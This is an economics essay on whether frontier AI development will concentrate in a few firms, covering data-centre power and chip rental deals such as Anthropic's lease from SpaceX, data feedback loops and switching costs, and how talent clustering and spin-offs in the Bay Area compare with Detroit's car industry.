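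The same regions also become congested, since each new data centre takes grid capacity that the next one needs. Epoch AI reports that requests to connect more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months, and new transmission lines take about ten years. Many builders now avoid these waits by generating their own electricity. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas power dedicated to data centres.

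Power needs therefore make it harder to concentrate chips at a single site. The largest block of spare capacity that Epoch AI found at an existing US gas plant was about 800 megawatts, while Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects that the largest training runs will need 4–16 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI still thinks developers will prefer one big campus for as long as they can get the power. A single campus needs only one set of permits and one workforce, and it has fewer network links that can fail. It would also suit any future training method that needs more communication between chips.

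Utilities also worry that a young AI company might go bankrupt and leave them with power lines that nobody needs. Epoch AI suggests this is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger partners to build data centres for them. So a newcomer may find it easier to rent a data centre than to build one.

### The largest sites

| Site | Main users | Size in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | Anthropic, renting from SpaceX | about 300,000 |
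| Project Rainier, Indiana | Anthropic, renting from Amazon | about 500,000 at the end of 2025 |
| Fairwater, Atlanta | Microsoft and its customers | about 500,000 in late 2025 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX and its tenants | 1.4 million planned |

These figures are Epoch AI's, except Fairwater's, which is calculated from Epoch's estimate of the site's training speed. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) ranked Fairwater Atlanta as the largest data centre at the time and expected Colossus 2 to be more than twice as powerful by the end of 2026. 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, was aiming for over a million chips at Colossus 2 by the same date.

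Microsoft packs chips densely at each Fairwater site and connects them in a single network. It also links the Atlanta site to one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away, with a dedicated fibre line so that both can work on the same job.

No single data centre holds a large share of the world's AI compute. Project Rainier held about 3% of the working total at the end of 2025, so that total could have filled dozens of sites its size.

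### Who gets the savings

A developer that can rent part of a giant site doesn't have to be a huge company. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, which takes extra engineering but makes it less dependent on any one supplier.

In the most striking lease, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. They have since enlarged the deal to as much as $120.5 billion in total, according to Anthropic's registration statement, as cited in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). According to the same statement, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December.

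Anthropic needed the chips to serve customers. Alderson's *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (2026) describes how it had been rationing subscribers' usage at busy hours. Anthropic's compute chief said the Colossus capacity was for inference, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026).

SpaceX's reasons for the lease are less certain. Its filing presented it as a way to earn money from idle capacity. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays when it tried to link Colossus 1 to two campuses more than ten miles away. The report attributes the trouble partly to old network equipment and a mixture of chip generations. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because light covers ten miles of fibre in under a tenth of a millisecond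 and NVIDIA's test worked with a delay of 21 milliseconds. Multi-site training seems to depend on engineering skill as well as cables, and a newcomer can't rent that skill as easily.

The landlord appears to keep much of the gain. The original terms were $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, or about $3,800 a month per chip. By Epoch AI's figures for chip prices and construction, an H100 and its share of a data centre cost about $50,000. The rent would cover that in 13 months of a three-year contract. This estimate is rough because some of the chips are newer and cost more. A good part of the margin probably also comes from the chip shortage, and would shrink if supply caught up.

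Smaller developers can also rent data-centre capacity. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, reports that the start-up Reflection AI will pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029, about a twentieth of Anthropic's full rate.

But a rental market can also give an owner a reason to stop competing. SpaceX, for example, can't rent out the chips it uses to train its Grok models. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money from Anthropic and Google, and that Musk has warned that renting out chips might pay better than developing new AI.

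### When the landlord is a rival

SpaceX, Google and Amazon develop their own models, so they could refuse to rent capacity to a competitor or charge it more. Azoulay and colleagues had this kind of rationing in mind when they predicted an oligopoly.

Suppose a landlord earns rent R from a rival developer and could get R′ from the next-best tenant. Let G be the extra profit its own models would make if the rival lost the chips. Evicting the rival pays if

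G > R − R′.

In June SpaceX told the US securities regulator that Anthropic's capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". If so, R′ is close to R, and even a small gain for Grok would justify eviction. In a glut, R′ would be low and SpaceX would have good reason to keep Anthropic. Rationing is therefore most tempting during a shortage, when the evicted developer would also find it hardest to replace the chips.

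One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, equal to about half of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill. Either side can give 90 days' notice to end the agreements, starting in January 2027 for one and March for the other. Musk has said SpaceX asked for the short term.

So far SpaceX has expanded the lease rather than rationing capacity, more than doubling its monthly value and agreeing to a longer period without an exit. A landlord that evicted one developer would also alarm its other tenants. Google has a further reason for restraint because, as an investor in Anthropic, it profits when Anthropic does well.

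### What would show that site scale matters

The clearest evidence that concentrating chips helps would be a developer that pulled ahead because its chips were in one place. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 and 2 held nearly 90% of xAI's compute, while Anthropic's largest site held about 40% of its own. Anthropic's models ranked higher throughout the following autumn. This is only weak evidence against the importance of site scale, because the two companies differ in many other ways. Grok 5, which SpaceX was training at Colossus 2 in May 2026, will be a better test. A large lead over models from developers with as much compute spread over more sites would suggest that concentration helps.

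If the loss from splitting a training run across sites grew with the size of the model, a developer without a giant site would fall further behind with each generation. In published tests the loss has, if anything, shrunk as models grew, but the models tested were far smaller than those at the frontier.

Even a large technical advantage from putting chips in one place would limit the number of frontier developers only if tenants couldn't share it. Signs of this would include data centre owners refusing to rent to rivals who would pay the going rate, or renting them chips for inference while keeping the best-connected blocks for their own training. A stronger sign would be a developer losing its lease and dropping out of the frontier because it couldn't find another.

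## Whether user data and switching costs lock in a leader

A newcomer with enough chips and money must still win customers from established developers. Those developers might keep their customers through direct network effects, a data feedback loop, or switching costs, which make leaving expensive or tiresome even when a rival has a better model.

Korinek and Vipra found that direct network effects are weak in AI. Developers have tried to create them with marketplaces for add-ons, like phone app stores. In *Up the Stack*, an August 2026 essay on how AI companies could make lasting profits, Narayanan and Kapur judge that OpenAI's GPT Store was unsuccessful and that Claude's plugins do little to keep customers from leaving. Any lock-in would therefore have to come mostly from data or switching costs.

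### When a lead in data lasts

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model two firms whose products improve as customers use them. The firms compete on price in every period. Whichever offers the better deal gets all the customers and their data, so each win makes the next one easier. How much easier depends on the learning curve, which relates the amount of data to product quality.

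Suppose, more simply, that a leader always has 80% of the users and collects four units of data a year, while a follower collects one. The table shows the leader's advantage in quality points under three learning curves.

| Years | Each unit closes half the gap to a ceiling of 100 | Each doubling of data adds 20 points | Each unit adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 40 | 15 |
| 2 | 25 | 40 | 30 |
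| 3 | 12 | 40 | 45 |
| 5 | 3 | 40 | 75 |

A follower catches up only if returns to data diminish quickly, as they do when a product can get only so good. In the middle column, each extra unit of data is worth less than the one before, but the follower never catches up because the leader always has four times as much data. If data followed the power law used earlier for compute, a follower with a quarter of the leader's data would have an error rate that stayed about 7% higher than the leader's.

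A follower that expects to catch up can also subsidise customers in the meantime. Suppose both firms have the same learning curve and the leader has already reached the top. In Hagiu and Wright's model, the newcomer still wins the market if its product is better in other respects by at least

(1 − δ) × (g₀ + δg₁ + δ²g₂ + …).

Here gⱼ is the quality gap due to data that would remain after the newcomer had served customers for j periods, and δ is today's value of a dollar earned next period. Let δ be 0.9 and the initial gap 100 points. If the newcomer closes half of the remaining gap each period, it needs an advantage of only 18 points from something else, such as a better training method. If it closes only a tenth each period, it needs 53 points. This assumes that someone will fund its losses, as AI investors have so far been willing to do.

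Hagiu and Wright also consider S-shaped curves, where data are of little use until a firm has a minimum amount. A technical advance that brings both firms closer to that minimum helps the leader, which reaches it first. Once both have passed it, an advance that brings both closer to the ceiling helps the follower.

Gans (2024) argues in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* that lasting market power depends on whether firms can trade data. A follower that can buy good data doesn't need to wait to collect it from its own users. Contractors already sell expert-written examples and practice tasks to several competing AI labs. But these suppliers can lose their independence. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest, and Google and OpenAI reportedly moved their work elsewhere.

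### Measured returns in forecasting and search

*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2018) measured how much additional data improved Amazon's weekly forecasts of product sales. In theory, forecast error should fall with the square root of the amount of data, so halving the error takes four times as much data. A longer sales history improved a product's forecasts, with diminishing returns. Having more products in the same category made almost no difference. Forecasts also improved over the years independently of either kind of data, probably because Amazon's engineers built better models.

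Search engines learn from which results people click. Liu, McAfee and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Effects in Web Search*, tracked previously unseen queries on two large search engines. Some of these queries collected 1,000–2,000 clicks in a calendar year, and the quality of their rankings improved by 2–3% over that time. The larger engine learned faster. Liu and colleagues also point out that scale might matter only up to a size that any serious entrant would easily reach.

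The kind of data also affects the returns. In *Learning from Data and Network Effects*, Schäfer and Sapi found that Yahoo's results for a keyword improved as more people searched for it. Their later paper, *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023), found that Yahoo learned more efficiently from a new user when it knew more about each user. Studies that count only the number of searches may therefore underestimate a large search engine's advantage.

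The best evidence comes from an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. In *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?* (2025), Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues had Cliqz keep its algorithm fixed and vary the amount of data from past searches. They also asked people to rate results from Cliqz, Google and Bing without knowing which engine had produced them. Cliqz came close to Google when it had enough data. Rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic in their data, accounted for the overall difference in quality. A small search engine can therefore match Google on popular queries and still give worse results on most searches.

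Measurements within one company may also miss how competition magnifies a small lead. *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019) simulates firms that learn only from the users they attract, while most users choose the firm with the better reputation. A small initial data advantage led to a large difference in market share, because the weaker firm had too few users to learn from. If enough users chose at random, the firm with the better algorithm won. *Competing Bandits* (2020) adds that a better algorithm collects more useful data, so the amount of data is only part of the advantage.

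Some of this carries over to language models. They now handle routine requests well, so customers will probably notice differences in unusual and difficult work, where a small developer sees few examples. But a language model can often do an unfamiliar task by drawing on related text and practice problems, while older search engines depended much more on clicks for the specific query. Chat is also harder to learn from than clicks, because a user who stops typing may be satisfied or may have given up.

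### Whether reinforcement learning has replaced user data

Goldstein and Salib argue that user data is "to a first approximation, irrelevant" because models now improve mainly through reinforcement learning on problems that engineers build. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on environments where models practice such problems, which supports their argument.

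Model rankings also suggest that the volume of user conversations doesn't drive progress. ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users in February 2026, many times as many as Claude, but Anthropic's best models scored as high as OpenAI's or higher that autumn. However, Anthropic was especially popular with programmers, and data from coding may be much more useful than data from chat.

Coding tools show how reinforcement learning can run on user data. In September 2025 Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, described how it trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model earned 0.75 points when the programmer accepted a suggestion, lost 0.25 when the programmer rejected it, and scored zero when it stayed silent. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected score for making a suggestion is

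0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model learned to make suggestions only when it expected programmers to accept more than a quarter of them. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often.

This method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so a rival can't catch up by buying old logs. Cursor handled more than 400 million requests a day and needed up to two hours to release a new version and collect data on it. A competitor with 1% of the traffic would need about eight days to collect the same amount. That is a disadvantage, but not a prohibitive one if each round of training improves the model only a little. Cursor's result also concerns short edits, so it is weaker evidence about long tasks, where the reward comes later and is harder to attribute to any one decision.

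Contracts restrict how much user data developers can train on. In August 2025 Anthropic asked users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their conversations and coding sessions, and the permission was switched on by default. It keeps the data for up to five years if they agree and normally for 30 days if they don't. The change excluded business plans and the API, which together brought in most of Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI trains on consumer conversations unless people opt out, and by default doesn't train on data from its API or business products. The most valuable professional work is therefore largely unavailable for training.

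According to Narayanan and Kapur, a feedback loop built on companies' data hasn't developed yet because companies are wary of handing over their code, documents and records of what agents did. They warn that a developer may need only one willing customer in each industry to start such a loop. For example, a bank that accepted a large discount in return for its data could help the developer improve its model for every other bank. But rival developers could make the same offer to another bank, so several might end up with similar data and none with a lasting lead.

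Physical work, which Goldstein and Salib treat as a possible exception, may depend more on user data. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026), which draws on robotics, concludes that much depends on how long a firm keeps learning from extra use. Homes and building sites vary so much that this learning could continue for a long time, and they are harder to simulate than a mathematics exam.

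Goldstein and Salib's argument probably holds for ordinary chat, but they are wrong to apply it to all user data. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score the results, and customers who run coding agents supply both.

### Why people stay with Google

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used a field experiment with US desktop users to separate some of the reasons people stay with a leader. They made some Google users choose a search engine, paid others to try Bing for two weeks, and changed the default to Bing for a third group.

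Requiring people to choose a search engine raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points, according to an earlier version of the paper, so the effort of changing a setting explains little of Google's dominance. But a third of those who accepted payment to try Bing wanted to keep using it afterwards, and many people whose default had changed never switched back. The 2026 version estimates that Bing's share would double if people judged its quality correctly, paid attention and could switch without effort.

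Allcott and colleagues also concluded that giving Google's data to competitors "may only have a minor effect on market shares", as Tech Brew (2025) reports. This is compatible with the Cliqz experiment. More data could improve a small search engine's results without winning it many users, because most people would never try it. Hagiu and Wright point out that sharing data can also reduce competition for customers beforehand, because a newcomer expecting to receive the leader's data has less reason to subsidise them. In some cases, this leaves customers worse off.

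Default settings could matter for AI assistants too. *Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) argues that market power increasingly comes from controlling how future data are generated and who can access them. Google can put Gemini in its browser, phones and office software, and in January 2026 Apple announced that Google's models would power a new version of Siri. A start-up can't easily obtain that kind of distribution, even with an excellent model. Companies that buy AI are probably less affected by defaults than people using a search engine, because they often test several models before signing a contract.

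### Memory, workplace software and agents

An assistant that remembers a customer's projects and preferences becomes more useful to that customer without improving for anyone else. Hagiu and Wright call this within-user learning. It creates a switching cost that grows over time, because a new assistant starts without what the old one has learned. In their model, within-user learning gives the leader the same chance of winning as learning across users does, but a smaller profit, because customers who foresee being locked in demand a lower price at the start.

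A product that learns in both ways can have a network effect. A customer who expects to stay for years wants the assistant that most other people will choose, because their use will keep improving it. Hagiu and Wright think Google search benefits from this even though trying Bing is free.

Narayanan and Kapur see little lock-in to the model itself. Software developers use tools that can send a request to any supplier, and the leading models behave similarly. But a company may build documents, custom instructions, tests and automated procedures around one supplier's product. Its employees learn that product's quirks and may lose some of their ability to do the work unaided. Multi-year contracts and prepaid credits add a financial reason to stay.

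People can also become attached to a model's personality. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then brought the old model back after users protested. These users were attached to a particular model, so their attachment hindered OpenAI's own upgrade.

Agents could create the strongest lock-in. Anthropic launched Claude Tag in June 2026 as more of a digital colleague than a tool. Such an agent might learn how every team in a company works, including things nobody has written down. Narayanan and Kapur compare it to an employee the company could never fire, unless developers make that knowledge portable.

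The same essay gives reasons why lock-in might not happen. Most of a company's records sit in software from firms such as Salesforce and SAP, which AI developers don't control. Open standards could let customers replace the model and keep everything around it. Large buyers can also insist on portability before they sign. Developers have a reason to help customers leave their rivals, and Anthropic already lets people import what another assistant remembers about them.

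### How often customers switch

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, surveyed heads of information technology at 100 companies in 2025. It found that 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, added Claude to its office assistant in September 2025. Google's Gemini 4 Neon gained share quickly on OpenRouter, where changing models takes very little work.

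A company can use several suppliers without leaving any of them. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers in mid-2025 and found that only 11% had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. Even so, Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of companies' API spending had halved since 2023. In a market growing this fast, a rival can gain share by winning new spending without taking existing customers, so lock-in would be much easier to detect if growth slowed.

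Rapid changes in the lead can also discourage switching. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on AI and a rival's model is worth 20% more to it, but its own supplier will catch up in three months. Switching would gain it

$1 million × 20% × ¼ = $50,000,

or less than three weeks' spending. A company that only has to change a line of code will switch anyway. One that must retrain staff and rebuild its agents will probably wait for its supplier to catch up.

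Switching costs protect any developer with established customers, including one that has temporarily fallen behind. This favours a small, lasting group of developers over a monopoly, because each can keep its own customers while newcomers struggle to win any. A strong data feedback loop would instead favour a single leader. So far there is better evidence for switching costs than for such a loop, though most of it comes from search engines and surveys rather than from AI developers' records.

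### What data would settle the question

A developer could repeat the Cliqz experiment by training copies of one model with different amounts of user data and testing them on both common and rare tasks. If each doubling of data kept improving the model by about the same amount, a leader with more users would have a lasting advantage. If the improvement soon stopped, a follower would need only enough users to reach that point. The experiment should test chat and coding agents separately, and compare the gains with those from spending the same money on built training environments.

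The most useful evidence on switching costs would be records of what individual customers did after a rival released a clearly better or cheaper model. If switching costs matter, customers with years of stored memory and working agents should leave less often than similar customers who use only the API. The records would need to include how each customer divides its spending, because a company can keep its old contract while giving all its new work to a competitor. If departures rose soon after the release of a tool for moving memory between assistants, that would suggest stored memory had been holding customers back.

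## What developers gain from sharing a city

A newcomer that can rent chips and win customers still needs people who know how to train a frontier model. Many of them work within an hour's drive of each other in the San Francisco Bay Area. If being near rivals makes it easier to hire and learn, clustering could keep more developers in business. The effect would be much smaller if the largest companies took most of the benefit.

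### Marshall's three explanations

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall offered three reasons why trades such as cutlery making in Sheffield stayed in the same towns for generations. Skilled workers gather where many employers want their skills. Suppliers of specialised tools and services set up where they can serve several customers. Ideas also pass between neighbours, so that "the mysteries of the trade become no mysteries".

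A shared pool of workers helps because firms rarely all expand at once. Suppose each firm needs 50 researchers in a bad year and 150 in a good one, with equal chances. A firm alone in its town needs 100 on average, and its demand swings 50% either way. Sixteen such firms in one city need 1,600 researchers on average, and their combined demand typically varies by only 200, or 12.5%, because some firms' bad years coincide with others' good ones. This steadier demand lets people risk joining a start-up, since they can find another job nearby if it fails. The benefit shrinks if every firm booms and slumps together, as AI developers might if investors lost confidence in the whole industry.

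Marshall's explanations are hard to tell apart within one industry, because two car makers in the same town share workers, suppliers and ideas at once. Ellison, Glaeser and Kerr (2010), in *What Causes Industry Agglomeration?*, compared different industries instead, since some pairs trade heavily but employ different kinds of workers, while others hire similar workers but never trade. They tested which connections best predicted that two industries would locate in the same states, using 7,381 pairs of American manufacturing industries.

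The table shows how far an increase of one standard deviation in each factor raised the tendency to locate together, also in standard deviations.

| Factor | Effect |
|---|---|
| Same natural advantages, such as a coast or cheap energy | 0.16 |
| Trade with each other | 0.15 |
| Similar workers | 0.12 |
| Shared technology | 0.10 |

The last three effects are too similar in size to rank with confidence. Neighbouring industries might also have begun to trade with each other or hire similar workers because they were neighbours. Ellison and colleagues checked for this using data on the same industries in Britain and on American plants far from the industry they were being compared with, and trade and similar workers still mattered.

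Trade probably gives AI developers less reason to share a city than workers or ideas do, because a model reaches its customers over the internet and its developer can rent chips in Indiana or Tennessee. The study may understate the importance of ideas, since it measured them through patents and formal research. Know-how that an engineer takes to a new job would instead be counted as a benefit of employing similar workers.

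### Whether ideas stay local

In 1993 Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson used patent citations to trace the spread of ideas. Patents cite earlier patents on related inventions, so citations might show who learned from whom. But chip makers cluster, so many citations between chip patents would be local even if no engineer learned from a neighbour. To account for such clustering, the researchers matched each citing patent with a control patent from the same technology class and of about the same date that did not cite the original. Even after companies' citations of their own patents were excluded, the citing patents came from the original's metropolitan area two to six times as often as the controls did.

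Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean repeated the exercise in 2005 with much narrower technology classes, and the local effect within the United States largely disappeared. Yasusada Murata, Ryo Nakajima and two colleagues found the effect again in 2014 by measuring the distances between inventors instead of using city boundaries. In *Reversed Citations and the Localization of Knowledge Spillovers* (2017), Arora, Belenzon and Lee studied citations that were unlikely to reflect any transfer of knowledge. They concluded that local transfer may well exist but that patent citations probably don't capture it.

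Inventors also appear to produce more when more people in their field work nearby. In a 2021 study of American patents from 1971 to 2007, Enrico Moretti estimated that an inventor's output is proportional to the size of the local cluster raised to the power 0.0676. Moving to a cluster twice as large would raise output by 4.8%, and moving to one ten times as large by 17%.

Promising inventors may choose large clusters, though, which would make the clusters look productive even if they did nothing to help inventors. Moretti tried to rule this out by following inventors who moved between cities. To deal with other hidden causes, such as local subsidies, he also used an instrument, a source of change in cluster size that should not affect local inventors in any other way. It was based on how many inventors the cluster's firms employed in other cities.

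Neither result held up when Wiebe (2026) redid both tests in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*. The test of inventors who moved had left out the change in cluster size caused by the move. Wiebe included it and found no effect, although errors in the data on who moved could be hiding a real one. The instrumental-variable test had a coding error that mixed up cities, and the corrected estimates were not statistically significant. The *American Economic Review*, which published Moretti's study, has accepted Wiebe's comment.

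Wiebe's blog post *Moretti replication published in AER* describes eight smaller problems. Correcting one of them reversed a result, and patents from larger clusters now appear to be of lower quality, as measured by citations. Correcting another made the correlation between cluster size and output much stronger in the largest clusters. None of the eight concerns Moretti's case study of Rochester, New York, where other companies' inventors became less productive after Kodak declined, but the case study covers only one city.

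*Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026) uses differences in state income tax to deal with selection. A tax rise in New Jersey might lead an inventor to move to California for reasons unrelated to California's research. The study covers 9,178 moves by top inventors, the 5% with the most patents over the previous ten years. One extra arrival raised the patents of inventors already in the area by 6%. The gain was 4% among locals who neither shared an employer nor had patented with the newcomer.

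This is better evidence than Moretti's that gains reach other firms. But the average area in the data received a top inventor about every two and a half years, while the area around Santa Clara received about 22 a year, so one more arrival probably matters much less there. Patents are also a poor measure of AI progress because developers keep many of their methods secret.

### Where the frontier developers are

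| Place | Developers at or near the frontier |
|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI |
| Beijing | Moonshot, Zhipu |
| Hangzhou | Alibaba, DeepSeek |
| Shanghai | MiniMax |

The five American developers have their main AI offices in California between San Francisco and Mountain View, about 35 miles apart. Grouping the ten developers by place gives an HHI of

50² + 20² + 20² + 10² = 3,400,

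or about three equal places, compared with 1,000 when each developer counts separately. London is missing from the table only because Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters there, belongs to Google.

Venture capital is concentrated in the same way. Crunchbase, which tracks start-ups, counted about $90 billion of venture funding for Bay Area companies in 2024, more than half of the US total. By November 2026 Anthropic alone had raised about $220 billion, including its share sale. One or two companies can account for most of a city's funding, so the total is a poor measure of how many start-ups have a chance. Investors mostly fund companies in San Francisco but don't need to be there themselves. Some of the money comes from state funds in Singapore and Abu Dhabi.

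Researchers are more spread out. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. American institutions employed 42% of the top fifth and Chinese institutions 28%, although 47% had earned their first degree in China. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford looked up about 200 people credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. A developer can evidently get close to the frontier with few people from the Bay Area.

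Beijing and Hangzhou have their own sources of talent. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, where Moonshot's founder also studied. DeepSeek's founder studied at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and funded the company through his hedge fund. London has had a world-class laboratory, DeepMind, since 2010, but its former staff started most of their best-known companies elsewhere, including Inflection in California and Mistral in Paris. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, stayed in London for the start-up Ineffable Intelligence. A city can therefore have plenty of researchers but only one leading developer.

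### How departures create new developers

Clustering adds developers most clearly through spin-offs, companies whose founders previously worked for another firm in the industry. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up their own company in the same city in 2021. Korinek and Vipra write that the founders disagreed with OpenAI's increasingly commercial direction. The founders brought experience from GPT-3, then the leading language model, that would have taken an outsider years to acquire.

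OpenAI recruited its first chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, from Google. He left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, and OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. In 2017, eight Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. All eight later left, and seven founded companies, including Adept and Character.AI, which both stopped developing frontier models in 2024. Anthropic, also founded by former OpenAI employees, was the only one of these spin-offs among the leading developers in late 2026.

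Employees in California can more easily leave to join or start a rival because the state's courts refuse to enforce most non-compete agreements, which would bar them from doing so for some time. The rule dates from 1872. British courts enforce such agreements if they are reasonable, and Google DeepMind has reportedly barred some departing London staff from joining rivals for up to a year. Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years if the employer pays compensation. Much of what an AI researcher knows about the best methods may be out of date after a year.

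Michigan banned non-competes until 1985, when its legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident, as part of a wider reform. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used the repeal as a natural experiment and found that inventors' moves between employers then fell by about 8% relative to states that still didn't enforce the agreements, a fairly small effect. California's ban can't explain the Bay Area's lead by itself, since it also covers Los Angeles and San Diego, which have no frontier developer of their own.

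Employees also carry know-how between existing developers. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire reported that about a third of OpenAI's new staff left within two years, compared with a fifth of Anthropic's. Engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. Anthropic's rapid growth from a much smaller base probably explains part of that imbalance.

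Much of what employees bring to a rival developer is knowledge of what failed. Someone who knows that twenty promising ideas didn't work can save their new employer from testing them, even without taking any documents.

### Why large developers keep much of the gain

That knowledge is worth most to the company with the largest research budget. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research compute other than final training runs. If new hires had helped it avoid 5% of that spending, it would have saved about $225 million. A start-up that spent $100 million on research compute could not save that much even if the same people made all of its spending unnecessary.

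This helps to explain the pay that developers offered in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that summer that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of as much as $100 million. Meta said such offers were limited to a few senior people. Employing 50 experienced researchers at $10 million a year each would cost a developer $500 million a year, which is 1% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 but more than a third of everything Inflection raised in 2023.

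Higher pay can't quickly produce more experts, because people take years to gain experience with frontier models. When one developer raises its offers, the others mostly have to match them. Clustering can make this worse, since an engineer who changes jobs within San Francisco doesn't have to move house or take children out of school. Start-ups there can recruit from OpenAI more easily, but they can also lose staff more easily to companies like Meta.

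Korinek and Vipra point out that researchers prefer employers with enough compute for cutting-edge work, and that developers use access to compute to recruit them. A newcomer with fewer chips therefore has to offer higher pay. Universities have the same problem. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022, which leaves fewer people to teach the next generation.

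Shares can keep employees from leaving even where contracts can't. Employees who leave forfeit their unvested shares, and they lose the most at companies whose value has risen fastest. A start-up can offer a larger stake in a smaller company, but its shares are much riskier than those of a developer with $81 billion in annualised revenue.

Secrecy can either increase or reduce the benefits of sharing a city. Most laboratories published their methods fairly freely until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Four months later, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its hardware and how the company had trained it. When papers contain less, hiring and conversation become more important ways to learn methods, which favours developers near the people who know them. But a company can also divide a project so that each employee knows only part of it. Trade-secret law also still applies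 in California, and in August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of taking secrets to OpenAI.

Hiring can also spread knowledge without adding a developer. When Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, their experience stayed in the industry, but one fewer company was training frontier models.

### How Detroit gained a cluster and lost its car makers

The American car industry had both spin-offs and a shakeout. The number of car makers peaked at about 270 in 1909. By 1941 there were nine, and General Motors, Ford and Chrysler made most of the cars. All three were based in or near Detroit, where only a small minority of the early companies had started.

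In *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit*, Klepper (2007) used data on the origin, location and years of production of every company that entered the industry between 1895 and 1966. He traced the Detroit cluster to four successful early companies in the area, whose employees fell out with their managers and founded successful companies nearby. Henry Ford, for example, left the Henry Ford Company (which became Cadillac) in 1902 after quarrelling with its backers, and founded the Ford Motor Company a year later.

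Klepper argued that shared workers and suppliers did not cause the clustering. If they had, companies with no connection to the local leaders should also have survived longer in Detroit than elsewhere, and they didn't. The spin-offs seem to have succeeded because their founders had learned the business at good companies, and they stayed in Detroit because their founders lived there.

In *The Determinants of Geographic Concentration of Industry*, Cabral, Wang and Xu (2011) fitted a model of the early car industry that included both spin-offs and traditional local advantages. They found that traditional local advantages mattered most, partly because related local industries helped new firms to start. They accept that spin-offs contributed, but regard them as a special kind of local advantage. The two explanations are hard to separate in AI too. Anthropic benefited both from what its founders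 had learned at OpenAI and from the many other people in the city it could hire.

*The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, an earlier working paper by Klepper, attributes the shakeout to a different cause, the strong advantages of entering early. By the time later competitors arrived, the early companies had grown large, and size made research more profitable. An improvement that cut costs by $10 a car would be worth $1 million a year to a company making 100,000 cars annually, but only $10,000 to one making 1,000. The large company could therefore afford more research, which lowered its costs further. Smaller companies closed or sold out, even though they could hire from the same local workforce.

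The parallel with AI is close. A better training method is also worth more to a developer with more customers. Disagreements have also produced AI spin-offs, including Anthropic, which now has more revenue than OpenAI, the company its founders left. Similarly, in Detroit, Olds was the best-selling carmaker in the early 1900s, but it became part of General Motors in 1908 and Ford went on to outsell every other maker. Spin-offs changed which carmakers led the industry, but they didn't stop it from shrinking to a few companies.

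More companies could survive in AI than did in cars. Detroit eventually supplied most of a large national market, whereas the governments of China and the United States both want AI developers of their own. Two national clusters could each go through a shakeout and still leave more companies than a single cluster would.

### More developers or fewer places

The entry formulas suggest that cheaper hiring alone would add very few developers. Suppose the Bay Area's pool of workers cut a developer's staff costs by a third. Staff and other spending apart from compute made up 30% of Anthropic's costs in 2025, so a developer with similar costs would save about 10%. Under the square-root formula, the number of developers would then rise by a factor of

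√(1/0.9) ≈ 1.05.
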